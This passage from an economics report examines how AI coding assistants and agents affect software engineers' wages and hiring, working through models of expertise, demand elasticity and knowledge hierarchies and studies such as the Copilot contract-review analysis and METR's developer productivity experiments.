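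They then compared government job descriptions from 1977 and 2018 for 303 American occupations, using software that matches tasks by meaning even when the wording has changed. When the expertise required by an occupation's tasks rose by one standard deviation, a large change, its hourly pay rose by about 18% relative to other occupations. But a rise in expertise one tenth that size went with a relative fall in employment of about 5% over a decade. Occupations that gained tasks tended to gain both pay and jobs.

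These are correlations, and changes in pay might have led employers to redesign jobs. Autor and Thompson therefore calculated how each occupation's expertise would have changed if it had lost all the routine tasks it contained in 1977, the kind computers later did best. Pay later rose in occupations where this calculation predicted more expertise and fell, relative to other occupations, where it predicted less.

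Both clerk jobs fit the pattern, since pay and employment moved in opposite directions in each. In MIT Sloan's *A new look at how automation changes the value of labor*, Thompson adds the example of taxi drivers, whose knowledge of local streets lost its value when satellite navigation arrived. The result was "lower wages, but many more drivers".

### Is writing code the expert part of programming?

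Most adults can't write a program, so coding looks like the expert part of the job. If agents take it over, people who understand a business but never learned to code could build its software themselves. Programmers whose hardest task was coding would then be in the same position as the inventory clerks. More people would make software, many perhaps without "engineer" in their job title, and they would earn less for it.

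But basic coding can be a chore for a senior engineer, whose hardest tasks include choosing a design that several teams can accept and working out why a system fails only under heavy traffic. If agents take over basic coding, the model predicts higher pay for senior engineers but fewer senior engineering jobs relative to other occupations.

This argument assumes that once a machine can do a task, nobody needs expertise in it any more. That assumption fits programming badly. A taxi driver can follow directions without knowing the streets, but an engineer who has to approve an agent's code probably still needs to be able to read it, and people have mostly learned to read code by writing it. As long as employers want a person to check the code, people will need to know how to code to enter the field, even if nobody writes code by hand. That requirement will end when people can safely accept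 code they don't understand.

The vocabulary measure is inconclusive. Autor and Thompson warn that it underestimates expertise in technical fields, where descriptions of difficult tasks often use common words such as "analyze", "test" and "develop".

Even where AI does let more people into an occupation, pay need not fall. Hosseini and Lichtinger (2026), in *Generative AI and Occupational Entry Barriers*, describe how AI pushes pay up by making each worker's output more valuable and down by enlarging the pool of people who can do the work, and either effect can be larger.

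### How much more software customers would buy

Autor and Thompson also assume that demand is elastic, meaning that when workers in a job become more productive, customers buy so much more of their output that total spending on it rises. This might not be true for software.

A simple model shows what depends on it. Suppose programmers' labor is the only cost of making software, their wages stay the same, and competition passes every saving on to customers. If a tool multiplies each programmer's output by A, the price of software falls to 1/A of its old level. Customers then buy A^e times as much, where e is the elasticity of demand, roughly the percentage by which purchases rise when the price falls by one percent. Each programmer produces A times as much as before, so the number of programmers needed is multiplied by

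A^e ÷ A = A^(e − 1)

If output per programmer doubles (A = 2) and e is 0.5, customers buy 41% more software and firms need 29% fewer programmers. If e is 1.5, purchases rise to 2.8 times their old level and firms need 41% more programmers. If e is 1, employment stays the same. A tenfold gain in productivity has larger effects, reducing employment by 68% when e is 0.5 and more than tripling it when e is 1.5.

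Wages stay the same only if people can enter and leave programming freely. Entry and exit take years, as the cobweb model shows, so pay adjusts in the meantime. If the number of programmers can't change at all, the same doubling of productivity raises their pay by 26% when e is 1.5 and halves it when e is 0.5. Higher pay then attracts newcomers, or lower pay drives people out, until wages are back where they started and employment has changed by the amounts above.

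The model overestimates employment because it assumes that labor is the only cost. Suppose programmers account for half the cost of a product, and the other costs, such as sales and computing, stay the same per unit sold. Doubling programmers' productivity then lowers the price by only 25%. With an elasticity of 1.5, customers buy 54% more, but meeting that demand takes 23% fewer programmers. The elasticity would have to be about 2.4 for employment to hold steady.

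There is little evidence on the actual elasticity. Demirer and colleagues found that the number of new applications had grown since mid-2025 in most of the four marketplaces they studied, including Apple's and Google's app stores, but total use of new applications in their first three months had not grown in any of them. That suggests people don't want many more apps, or haven't found the good ones yet. The study leaves out software that companies write for their own use, so it provides little evidence about demand for that software. A firm that could never afford a custom scheduling system might well buy one at a tenth of the price.

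This model treats all programmers as identical, so we can use it to predict whether the profession grows, but not which programmers gain or how the skill premium changes.

### The stage that holds up the rest

Speeding up one stage of software production may only leave more work waiting at the next. How much this matters depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another. When it is near zero, production needs both inputs, and a surplus of one adds almost no output.

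Take two equally important stages, coding and review. Let C be the amount of coding done, R the amount of review, and s the elasticity of substitution between them. A standard formula for output, Y, is

Y = [½C^r + ½R^r]^(1/r), where r = (s − 1)/s

Demirer and colleagues estimate an elasticity of 0.25 between AI's output and human effort, which makes r equal to −3. Suppose coding (C), review (R) and software output (Y) all equal 1 before the tool arrives, and an agent then multiplies coding by ten while review stays the same. The sum in the brackets is half of 0.001 plus half of 1, or 0.5005. Raising that to the power of −1/3 gives 1.26, so ten times as much code produces only 26% more software. Unlimited code would add almost nothing more, because the first term is already close to zero.

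If the two stages could replace each other more easily, the gain would be much larger. With an elasticity of substitution of 1, output would be 3.2 times as high.

The output added by an extra unit of review, ½(Y/R)^4, rises from 0.5 to about 1.26, or roughly 2.5 times as much. An extra hour of coding, even with the agent's help, adds only 0.25% of what it used to. Employers would therefore be eager to hire people who can review and would have almost no use for those who can only code.

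Coders could respond by becoming reviewers. Suppose the firm spent one hour on each stage before the tool, and coders can review as well as the existing reviewers. To get the most output from the same two hours, the firm would now spend 0.30 hours on coding and 1.70 on review. The table shows the results as multiples of their level before the tool.

| | Coders can't switch | Coders switch freely |
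|---|---|---|
| Software produced | 1.26 | 2.03 |
| Value of an hour of review if the price of software stays the same | 2.5 | 2.0 |
| The same, if the elasticity of demand is 1.5 | 2.2 | 1.3 |
| The same, if the elasticity of demand is 0.5 | 1.6 | 0.5 |

When coders can switch to reviewing, the firm produces much more, but reviewers lose most of their gain once the price of software falls. They also lose their entire advantage over coders, because an hour of either group's time is now worth the same. With an elasticity of demand of 0.5, both groups end up worse off than before the tool. If coders cannot switch, reviewers still gain at that elasticity, as they do whenever the elasticity of demand exceeds the elasticity of substitution, here 0.25.

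RFBerlin's *Will AI Make Workers Better Off?* makes the same point about whole occupations. When displaced workers can move easily, the shock spreads across the labor market and wage gaps narrow; otherwise, the workers exposed to it bear most of the loss.

Real programmers fall between the two columns. Engineers who write code can already review some of it, and many do so every week. But judging whether a change will break a payment system used by millions takes knowledge that a laid-off junior programmer can't acquire in a month. So the model predicts a lasting premium only for the kinds of review that few coders can learn quickly.

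It also assumes that agents don't review. In the model Demirer and colleagues use, each unit of AI output needs a certain amount of human checking, which can shrink as AI improves, in principle to zero. In the two-stage example, once coding has risen tenfold, doubling it again adds almost no output, but doubling the review done per hour would double output. Employers therefore have a strong incentive to buy tools that speed up or replace review. If agents ever reviewed as well and as cheaply as they code, human reviewers would no longer be the bottleneck and would lose their premium.

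### Who turns to whom for help

In 2000 the economist Luis Garicano proposed a model of firms as knowledge hierarchies, in which less knowledgeable people handle routine problems and pass hard ones to people who know more. In *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy* (2023), Ide and Talamàs added AI to a later version of this model.

People in this model differ in the share of problems they can solve. Workers take on problems as they come and ask a "solver" when they get stuck. Each question takes some of the solver's time, whether or not the solver knows the answer. Suppose a worker spends an hour on each problem and a question takes half an hour of the solver's time. Five workers who can each solve 60% of their problems will ask an average of two questions an hour, which fully occupies one solver. If the solver can handle 90% of all problems, the team solves an average of 4.5 out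 of every five, compared with three if the workers had no help.

A solver's knowledge is therefore worth more than a worker's because it applies to a whole team's problems, much as a star's talent reaches a whole audience in Rosen's superstar model. When workers know more, they ask fewer questions, so a solver can support a larger team.

Ide and Talamàs add AI agents that all have the same knowledge and that firms can run in very large numbers. Who gains depends on whether the AI is autonomous, meaning that it can take on problems by itself as well as answer questions. Non-autonomous AI only answers questions, and they give GitHub Copilot as an example.

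The table shows what people at four levels of knowledge would earn under their formulas, where 1 is the value of one solved problem. It is based on the economy they use for illustration, where people's knowledge is spread evenly from 0 to 100% of problems and questions take as long as in the example above.

| Share of problems the person can solve | No AI | Autonomous AI that solves 42.5% | Autonomous AI that solves 85% | Assistant that solves 42.5% | Assistant that solves 85% |
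|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.36 | 0.27 | 0.43 | 0.43 | 0.85 |
| 50% | 0.62 | 0.50 | 0.64 | 0.63 | 0.85 |
| 85% | 1.00 | 1.48 | 0.85 | 0.95 | 0.91 |
| 100% | 1.58 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 1.56 | 1.24 |

The assistant helps the least knowledgeable people most, because it answers their questions at almost no cost and can't do their jobs on its own. It does little for the most knowledgeable people and can hurt them, because fewer people need their advice. With the better assistant, the top earner loses about a fifth of their income.

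A weak autonomous AI has the opposite effect. It competes with the least knowledgeable people for routine work, and the best solvers supervise agents instead of helping people. The remaining workers must rely on less knowledgeable solvers. The most knowledgeable people gain because they can apply their knowledge to the output of cheap agents.

A strong autonomous AI helps people with the least knowledge enough to leave them better off than with no AI, and those with the most knowledge still gain. People whose knowledge is close to the AI's lose, because firms can now rent the same knowledge. A person who can solve 85% of problems earns 48% more while the AI is weak, but 15% less than at the start once it has caught up.

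The model can reconcile the Copilot experiments with the fear that agents will hurt juniors. Ide and Talamàs point out that the studies in which novices gained most tested assistants, and they warn against applying the results to AI that works independently. For programmers, the model predicts that autocomplete narrows the skill premium and early agents widen it. It also predicts that as agents improve, only engineers who know substantially more than the agents will keep the premium.

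That prediction depends on Ide and Talamàs's assumption that there are always more problems worth solving than people and agents can handle, so nobody is unemployed. When they drop this assumption and make computing power extremely plentiful, everyone who knows less than the AI loses their job. An AI that could solve every problem would also cut the pay of the most knowledgeable people. The model puts all knowledge on a single scale, but a real agent may write excellent code and still misunderstand what the customer wanted, which leaves work for people who are better at the things it does poorly.

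### Observations that would tell the models apart

The most useful test is to look at pay and employment together. If AI mainly changes how much programming employers want, pay and employment should move in the same direction, or only one should change. If it mainly changes how many people can do the work, pay and employment should move in opposite directions, as they did for the clerks.

Average pay can be misleading because it rises when firms lay off their least-skilled programmers, even if nobody gets a raise. The expertise model predicts the same combination of higher average pay and lower employment for a job that has lost its easy tasks. Autor and Thompson could not precisely separate this effect from changes in individual workers' pay in their data. A convincing test has to follow the pay of the same engineers over time.

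Newcomers' backgrounds would show whether coding was the barrier that kept people out of software work. If it was, employers should stop asking for programming experience in job advertisements, and accountants or nurses should start earning some of their income by building software. If employers ask for more programming experience instead, either coding knowledge still matters or the barrier was something harder than coding.

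If review is a bottleneck, code inside firms should pile up waiting for it, releases should grow much more slowly than the amount of code, and engineers trusted to approve changes should get raises that other engineers don't. If that pay advantage later shrinks as more people take up reviewing, the skill is easy to learn. If it shrinks because firms let agents approve code, the number of human reviewers should fall too.

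The hierarchy model is the only one in which the effect depends on how independently the AI works. Two similar firms could adopt equally capable AI, one as an assistant and the other as agents, and see opposite changes in the gap between junior and senior pay. The models also differ on senior jobs. In the expertise model, an occupation that loses its easy tasks shrinks relative to others, while in the hierarchy model, weak autonomous AI moves more people into problem-solving roles, including some who would not have qualified before. Firms would promote engineers earlier, and the average senior engineer would know less.

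Higher pay for senior engineers would fit almost all of these accounts. It would also be poor evidence that their advantage will last, because in both the expertise model and the hierarchy model, an expert's pay can rise while machines are well below the expert's level and then fall once they catch up. How much of a senior engineer's hardest work agents can do is a better guide than pay data to when that fall might happen.

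## The fall in junior hiring and the stability of senior employment

Since late 2022, employment has fallen among young Americans in the occupations most exposed to AI, but not among their older colleagues. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, found this pattern in records from the payroll company ADP. Their main sample covers between 3.5 and 5 million full-time workers a month, at American firms with records for every month from January 2021 to June 2026. They sorted occupations into five groups by AI exposure, using an AI model's ratings of how much of each occupation's work language models could help with or take over.

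### The 19% gap

Between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell about 11% in the two groups of occupations most exposed to AI and rose about 10% in the other three. Their employment in the exposed occupations was therefore about 19% lower than if it had grown as fast as in the others. In July 2025, this shortfall was 15%.

Experienced workers show no comparable gap. Employment of people aged 35 to 49 in the exposed occupations rose by about 10%, which is within the range for less exposed occupations. It might have risen more than that range if AI had made employers much keener on experience.

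Employers ended up with fewer young workers because they hired fewer of them. The rate at which young workers quit or were laid off fell in the most exposed occupations, by at least as much as in the least exposed ones. Brynjolfsson and colleagues note that an earlier paper by Hosseini and Lichtinger, *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change* (2025), used résumés and job postings and also found that fewer people were entering entry-level roles. A "seniority-biased" technology shifts demand from junior workers toward senior ones.

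How people use AI in an occupation also seems to matter. Anthropic publishes data on whether users of its AI model, Claude, hand over whole tasks or work alongside it, for example by asking it to explain something or check their work. Employment growth among 22- to 25-year-olds was markedly weaker in occupations where users hand over more tasks, and this association shrank with age. Where people mostly work alongside Claude, employment of young workers did not fall in the same way, and employment of workers over 40 grew slightly faster than in other occupations.

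The 19% figure covers more than programmers, since the most exposed group also includes customer service representatives, accountants, receptionists and chief executives. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues left out every computer occupation, the estimated gap between the most and least exposed groups only fell from 19.3 to 19.0 percentage points, so the software slump can't have produced the wider pattern by itself. In *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) call the fall in employment of young software developers "precipitous", but attribute it to several causes, including AI.

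### Other explanations for the gap

Brynjolfsson and colleagues say they have not shown that AI caused the gap. One difficulty is that the gap began changing before ChatGPT was released. Employment of young people in the most exposed occupations, relative to the least exposed, rose about 13 percentage points above its 2018–2019 level by mid-2020, then fell by about 30 points. The first 13 points of the fall only reversed the pandemic boom. The remaining 17 are harder to explain as a correction, because relative employment was back near its 2018–2019 level by November 2022 and kept falling for more than three years.

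Exposed occupations also employ many more graduates. In the least exposed group, no occupation has more than 35% college graduates among its workers. Adjusting for how many graduates each occupation employs halves the gap between the most and least exposed groups, from 18 points to 9, and leaves it only weakly significant. In the sample that starts in 2021, the same adjustment cuts the gap from 19 points to 6, and the remaining gap could easily be due to chance.

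The better estimate depends on why graduates are struggling. If the pandemic damaged their education, for example, the smaller gap is a more accurate measure of AI's effect. But if AI hurts young graduates because it is good at the things universities teach, adjusting for education removes part of the effect the study is meant to measure.

The gap is also much smaller in the American Community Survey, a large household survey by the Census Bureau. Between 2022 and 2024 it was about 13 points in the ADP payroll records and 2 points in the survey. However, the two sources nearly agree for professional, information and financial services, with a gap of 23 points in the ADP records and 21 in the survey. Most of the disagreement comes from education, health and public administration. The payroll records may therefore exaggerate the problem for young Americans in general, but they look more reliable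 for the industries where many programmers work.

To test whether higher interest rates could be responsible, Brynjolfsson and colleagues used other economists' estimates of how strongly each occupation's employment responds to rate changes. Occupations that are sensitive to interest rates, such as construction, tend to have little exposure to AI. Adjusting for this sensitivity left the gap at 18 points. The test is useful but not decisive, because the estimates come from before 2020 and mostly reflect industries that make goods. They may not capture how the 2022 rate increases affected software companies, which depended heavily on investors' willingness to wait for profits.

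A slowdown in hiring for any reason would also hit this age group hardest. Suppose an occupation has 25 workers of each age from 22 to 25, or 100 in total. Every year 25 of them turn 26, and employers normally replace them with 25 new graduates. If employers hire only 20 a year for three years, the group shrinks to 85, although nobody has lost a job and the number of older workers hasn't fallen. Exposed occupations are especially vulnerable because many require a degree, so people rarely start before 22. But the gap also appears in occupations where few workers have degrees, so this can't be the whole explanation.

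Comparing jobs within the same firm removes the effects of problems that hit the whole firm, such as a cash shortage. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues made this comparison, the decline in employment among young workers in AI-exposed jobs became statistically significant only in 2024. They concluded that other causes were at least partly responsible for the earlier fall. This is consistent with software job postings, which fell mostly before many employers used AI.

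The within-firm estimates are also sensitive to changes in data and method. In August 2025 they showed a decline of about 11% for young workers in the most exposed group. With newer data and better matching of job titles to occupations, the same calculation gave about 5%, which chance could explain. The estimate for the second most exposed group held up, at about 12%.

### Contract reviews as a natural experiment

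To isolate AI's effect, economists would ideally give AI tools to firms chosen at random. Raymond and Dillon (2026), in *AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand*, used the calendar of GitHub's sales department to approximate this experiment. They studied 5,414 large firms headquartered in the Americas or Europe, which together employ about 38% of American programmers. All of them already paid GitHub to store and manage their code before GitHub began selling Copilot to businesses in January 2023.

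Developers at a large firm usually can't install a new tool until lawyers, security staff and purchasing managers approve it, and getting them all to consider an unplanned purchase takes effort. But these people already reviewed the firm's GitHub contract, typically once a year, and that review was a convenient time to consider Copilot. A firm whose review fell in February 2023 got this opportunity nine months before one whose review fell in November. GitHub had fixed the review dates before Copilot went on sale to businesses, so they should have been unrelated to how many engineers a firm wanted to hire in 2023.

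The review dates affected when firms bought Copilot. In a typical month before their review, about 4% of firms without Copilot adopted it, and this share jumped in the month of the review. A year after their review, firms were about 20 percentage points more likely to have Copilot than firms still waiting for theirs.

Raymond and Dillon then compared hiring at the two groups of firms, using a difference-in-differences design. Their hiring data came from Revelio Labs, which compiles employment histories from online profiles, mostly on LinkedIn. The data run to June 2025 and cover eight technical roles, from software engineers to hardware designers. A year after a review, technical hiring was 7.6% lower than at firms still awaiting one. Reviewed firms also advertised about 14% fewer technical jobs, though this result is only weakly significant. Their vacancies did not stay open noticeably longer,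 which suggests that they wanted fewer people, not that they had trouble finding them.

This could still be a coincidence if firms set their hiring budgets around the same time as their GitHub reviews. Raymond and Dillon found no significant drop in hiring after the previous year's reviews, when firms could not yet buy Copilot, but they checked only two quarters after each review, and the Copilot effect is clearest in the third and fourth. Better evidence against a coincidence is that the firms did not hire fewer accountants after their reviews, which they probably would have done under a general hiring freeze. Firms with early reviews were larger on average, but allowing for different trends by size and industry hardly changed the results.

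### How a 7% fall becomes a 29% fall

The 7.6% fall in hiring is an average over all the reviewed firms, but the review did not change whether most of them had Copilot. To estimate the effect on the firms that adopted Copilot because of the review, Raymond and Dillon divide the fall in hiring by the rise in adoption, much as Cui and colleagues did with the company experiments. This method is valid only if reviews affect hiring through Copilot alone.

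Dividing 7.6% by 20 percentage points gives 38%, but they report 29%. The 29% comes from quarterly data, which they use to compare types of worker, while the 7.6% comes from monthly data. They also do the division in logarithms, because percentage changes do not scale linearly.

Four quarters after a review, the natural logarithm of quarterly technical hiring was 0.073 lower, which is a fall of about 7%. The review had raised the share of firms with Copilot by 21.5 percentage points. The implied change at the firms that adopted because of it is therefore

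−0.073 ÷ 0.215 = −0.340

Hiring at those firms was 29% lower than it would otherwise have been (e^(−0.340) ≈ 0.71). A firm that would have made 55 technical hires in a quarter would instead make about 39. The monthly figures give a reduction of 34% (−0.079 ÷ 0.193 ≈ −0.41, and e^(−0.41) ≈ 0.66).

The table shows the same calculation for other groups, with the logarithms converted to percentages. "Separations" includes both resignations and layoffs.

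| Quarterly number of | Change after a review | Rise in share of firms with Copilot | Implied effect of adopting | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical hires | −7% | 21.5 points | −29% | −61% to +9% |
| Junior software engineers hired | −10% | 21.1 points | −40% | −72% to +1% |
| Experienced software engineers hired | −3% | 21.1 points | −15% | −56% to +64% |
| Systems and infrastructure engineers hired | +5% | 23.8 points | +24% | −22% to +122% |
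| Technical separations | +3% | 21.5 points | +17% | −28% to +89% |

Every interval in the last column includes zero, so the size of these effects is very uncertain. The evidence that reviews reduced hiring at all is somewhat stronger, because the monthly fall of 7.6% and the 10% fall in junior software engineers hired are both statistically significant.

Raymond and Dillon found no significant rise in separations, and their monthly estimate rules out an increase of more than about 12% across all the reviewed firms. But at the firms that adopted because of a review, separations could have risen a good deal without showing up clearly in the data, as the last row of the table shows.

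### Which junior jobs disappeared

The best evidence that coding tools caused the fall is that it was concentrated in junior jobs with a lot of coding. Raymond and Dillon used an AI model to estimate how much of each job was coding, based on descriptions of jobs that people started between 2018 and 2022, before companies could buy Copilot. The share was 47% for software engineers, 19% for infrastructure engineers and 7% for systems engineers. The four roles with the most coding were software engineering, application development, data engineering and testing.

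A year after a review, junior hiring in those four roles had fallen about 16% relative to junior hiring in the other four. That difference is highly significant, unlike most of the estimates in the table. Experienced hiring showed no such pattern. A general cutback in hiring beginners should have affected all eight junior roles, and a cutback in technical work should have affected experienced hiring too.

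Raymond and Dillon calculate that adopting Copilot cut the share of junior technical hires who went into code-heavy roles from 72% to 52%. Some people who would have become software engineers may have found work in infrastructure or systems engineering instead. They found no sign that firms moved the jobs to India, but their estimates for India are too imprecise to rule this out.

The fall in junior hiring may not have affected only new graduates. Junior software engineers at these firms had finished their bachelor's degree an average of 4.8 years before starting the job, so many of them must have been what other companies call mid-level engineers, who write the most code.

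Firms wanted fewer junior programmers even though less experienced programmers often gained the most in the early Copilot experiments. A hypothetical firm with 1,000 programming tasks a month shows how this can happen. Juniors finish 10 tasks each and do 400 in total, while seniors finish 15 each and do the other 600, so the firm needs 40 of each. Copilot then raises a junior's output to 14 tasks and a senior's to 16, as the Microsoft estimates by job level suggest. The firm also finds 10% more work worth doing.

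If juniors still do 40% of the tasks, the firm now needs about 31 juniors and 41 seniors. If seniors take over 40 of the tasks that juniors used to do, it needs about 29 juniors and 44 seniors. In either case, the firm needs fewer juniors mainly because their productivity rose more than the seniors' did. It can reach the lower number of juniors without layoffs by not replacing those who leave or get promoted.

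Raymond and Dillon can't tell how much of the fall came from juniors' higher productivity and how much from seniors taking over their work. They suggest that junior coding tasks are easier to separate from the rest of the job. A manager can hand over a small feature and check the result. A senior engineer's coding is mixed with design and coordination, so an assistant that speeds up the coding doesn't replace the engineer.

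### Fewer outside hires and higher standards for experienced engineers

The number of experienced software engineers hired didn't change significantly, but the estimate is too imprecise to rule out a large fall or rise. After a review, firms filled about 13% fewer experienced software engineering jobs from outside the company, while the number they filled internally didn't change significantly. They may have become choosier about outside candidates.

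The experienced engineers they did hire were better qualified. On average, these engineers had 1.3 more years since their bachelor's degree than the usual 8.7, and the share with a master's degree or doctorate was 4.7 percentage points higher. The junior engineers the firms still hired were no more qualified than before. Firms still waiting for a review were recruiting from the same pool, so the layoffs that had put many experienced people on the market can't explain the difference.

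Copilot probably led some firms to ask for more experience, but the estimated increase is implausibly large. The extra 1.3 years is an average across all reviewed firms, and only about one in five of them had adopted Copilot because of the review. If Copilot caused the whole increase, experienced hires at those firms must have had more than six additional years of experience, which would mean replacing engineers in their early thirties with people close to forty. Raymond and Dillon also lack the degree year for about half of the jobs. The true increase is likely to be near the bottom of the study's margin of error, which runs from about 0.3 to 2.3 years averaged across all reviewed firms.

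This evidence suggests that experienced engineers in general are secure in their current jobs, more than that demand for them is surging. Someone who already works at a firm benefits if it prefers to fill senior posts internally. But an equally skilled engineer who has been laid off faces fewer openings and higher hiring standards.

### Slower growth in the number of coders

Programming employment has not collapsed, even though junior hiring has fallen. In *AI and Coder Employment* (2026), the Federal Reserve Board economists Crane and Soto tracked occupations where programming is an important skill, using the monthly household survey behind the official unemployment rate. They call these occupations "coders". The group includes software developers, computer programmers and database administrators, and accounts for about 3.7% of American employment.

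The number of coders grew by almost 5% a year before ChatGPT and has grown by about 1% a year since. In industries where more than a tenth of the workers are coders, growth fell from about 6% a year to zero. The results are similar without the pandemic period, and a clear slowdown remains if the comparison leaves out 2022 and 2023.

The slowdown might have happened because coders work in industries that were struggling. To check this, Crane and Soto calculated how many coders there would be if their share of each industry's workforce had stayed the same. For example, if half of all coders work in an industry that grows by 4% and the other half in one that grows by 2%, the number of coders should grow by 3%. If it doesn't grow at all, something that affects coders in particular must explain the missing 3 percentage points. With this adjustment, they estimate that coder employment has grown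 about 3 percentage points a year more slowly since ChatGPT's release than before it.

AI is an obvious possible cause, but other causes could also have affected coders more than their colleagues. If technology companies hired too many engineers relative to salespeople during the pandemic, correcting that mistake would reduce the proportion of coders even if AI had no effect. The tax rule that made software development more expensive would have reduced it too. Crane and Soto can't separate these causes because they have no comparison group of firms that adopted AI later.

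Crane and Soto's finding of slow growth is compatible with a sharp fall in hiring, because most of a firm's workers in any given year were already there the year before. The average firm in the contract review study employs 823 technical workers and hires about 18 a month. A 7.6% fall in hiring means about 16 fewer hires over a year, or 2% of its technical staff. Total employment can therefore look healthy for a long time while people trying to enter the profession struggle to find jobs. Crane and Soto do not separate coders by age, so their figures can't show how the slowdown was divided between junior and senior coders.

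### Why another study found more entry-level hiring

*Firms' GitHub Copilot Adoption and Labor Market Outcomes for Software Engineers* (Baird, Carpanelli and colleagues, 2026) reached nearly the opposite conclusion about the same product. In LinkedIn and GitHub data, firms that adopted Copilot had a 3% to 5% higher chance of hiring a software engineer in a given month, and entry-level hires accounted for the increase. New hires also listed about 5% more non-programming skills and no fewer programming skills. The study followed tens of thousands of companies over six years, according to *How AI coding assistants are reshaping enterprise demand for skills*, Probabl's interview with Carpanelli.

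One likely reason for the conflict is that firms choose when to adopt AI coding tools. Suppose a company plans to expand its software team, so it buys Copilot and hires ten graduates in the same year. A struggling competitor does neither. Anyone who compares the two will find that Copilot is associated with more entry-level hiring, even if the first company would have hired twelve graduates without it.

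The firms in Raymond and Dillon's sample did differ in this way. Before Copilot went on sale to businesses, those that later adopted it were on average more than twice as large as those that didn't. Their monthly hires equaled 2.8% of their workforce, compared with 2.15% at the other firms. Their software engineering staff had grown by 15.6% in the year to September 2022, compared with 9.6%.

Raymond and Dillon also show what happens when a study ignores these differences. They compared eventual adopters with firms that never adopted, before and after ChatGPT's release. Relative to the firms that never adopted, the adopters' technical hiring fell by 10%, but their technical workforce grew by nearly 7%. A researcher could therefore conclude that AI destroys jobs or that it creates them, depending on whether they looked only at hiring or only at the size of the workforce.

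The adopters hired unusually fast in the 2021 boom. Their hiring then dropped back toward normal, but most of the people they had taken on still worked there, so neither result measures Copilot's effect.

The two Copilot studies also measure hiring differently, and the measures can move in opposite directions. A firm that used to hire six juniors in one month of each quarter might now hire one every month. Its chance of hiring a junior in a given month has tripled, but it hires half as many. Raymond and Dillon found that firms hired fewer technical workers, but found no significant change in whether firms hired any in a given month.

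Both studies could be right about the firms they cover. The contract review study covers established companies that average more than 8,000 employees. The LinkedIn study covers many more companies, so a typical one is probably smaller. A small company that couldn't afford much software before might respond to cheaper coding by starting a project and hiring its first junior engineer. Still, the contract review study gives better evidence of Copilot's effect, at least at large firms, because its comparison doesn't depend on when firms chose to adopt it.

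The choice of comparison group can also make AI's effect look too large. The Stanford payroll study compares exposed occupations with less exposed ones, so any other problem in the exposed occupations counts toward the gap. Raymond and Dillon estimated how much this might matter for technical jobs. At the firms they studied, average technical hiring fell from 55.3 to 39.2 people a quarter between 2022 and 2024. This drop also happens to be 29%, but it includes every cause and every firm.

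Copilot accounts for about 19% of that decline if it affected only the firms that adopted it because of a review, and about 51% if it had the same effect on every firm that adopted it. The true share could lie between these figures, but firms that were eager to buy Copilot may have responded quite differently from those that adopted it because of a review. Candidates whom one firm turned away may also have found jobs at another, so the loss to the profession could be smaller than the sum of the losses at each firm.

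During the study period, Copilot mostly completed code and answered questions in a chat window. Enterprise versions of the coding agent Claude Code and of Cursor, a competing tool, came out after the data end. The firms also acted partly on guesses about what AI would soon be able to do. Raymond and Dillon cannot separate cuts that followed real productivity gains from cuts that managers made because they expected such gains. Some of the junior hiring may come back if managers expected too much, but it probably won't if agents now do what they expected.

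## Coding agents and the return to expertise

Suppose an online shop shows the wrong delivery date for orders placed just before a public holiday. An engineer using autocomplete had to find the faulty code, work out a fix, judge each suggestion as it appeared and run the tests. With a coding agent, the engineer describes the fault, and the agent searches the shop's files, edits the code that counts working days, runs the tests, reads the error messages and tries again until the tests pass.

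The engineer still has to decide what the program should do. If the warehouse is in Ohio and the customer is in Ontario, the engineer must choose which country's holidays count. If the engineer forgets, the agent will pick one, and the tests may pass either way. The engineer's work becomes mostly specifying the task, steering the agent when it goes wrong, and checking the result.

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) measured this division of labor in about 400,000 sessions with Claude Code, the company's coding agent, between October 2025 and April 2026. A typical session had about four exchanges, and each instruction led to around ten actions, such as reading a file or running a command. People made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as which approach to take and what counted as finished, but only 20% of the execution decisions, such as which files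 to change and what code to write.

Developers also use agents for some of the planning and checking. *Better AI models enable more ambitious work* (Melas-Kyriazi) reports on 500 companies that used Cursor between July 2025 and March 2026. Messages about architecture, or how the parts of a system fit together, rose 52% and those about code review rose 51%, compared with 15% for messages about the appearance of web pages. Cursor, which published the article, concludes that the developer's job is shifting toward managing what AI produces, but the same figures show that developers are using agents more for that work too.

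### Are experienced developers faster with agents?

The best-known experiment found that AI slowed skilled developers down. For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, METR recruited 16 developers who had worked on their open-source projects for an average of five years. The projects were large and had strict quality standards. The developers listed real tasks of about two hours each, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one. When they could, they mostly used Cursor with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet models.

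Across 246 tasks between February and June 2025, the developers took 19% longer when they were allowed to use AI. They had expected AI to reduce their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had reduced it by 20%. Economists and machine learning experts had predicted a reduction of nearly 40%.

METR fixed the tasks in advance because counts of commits or pull requests can rise when people split the same work into smaller pieces. But the setting was hard for AI because these developers knew their code too well to gain much from help understanding it, and only 44% had used Cursor before. METR warned that AI could still help in other settings and that later models might speed up even these developers.

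METR started a second experiment in August 2025, with newer tools and more people. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) explain in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* why they no longer trusted the experiment. The table uses the results in METR (2026), where a negative number means tasks took less time with AI.

| Developers | Change in time per task | Confidence interval |
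|---|---|---|
| Early 2025, 16 developers | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Late 2025, 10 of the same developers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Late 2025, 47 new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

The later results point to a speedup, but both intervals include zero. A bigger problem is that many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and 30% to 50% of participants said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do by hand. One avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI but 20 without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made people less willing to work without AI.

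Holding back such tasks can hide most of AI's benefit. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that each take ten hours by hand. AI cuts five of them to nine hours and the other five to two hours, saving 45% of the total time. If the developer submits only the first five, the measured saving is only 10%.

METR therefore thinks its estimates probably understate the speedup. It also had trouble measuring time, because some developers worked on something else while an agent was running.

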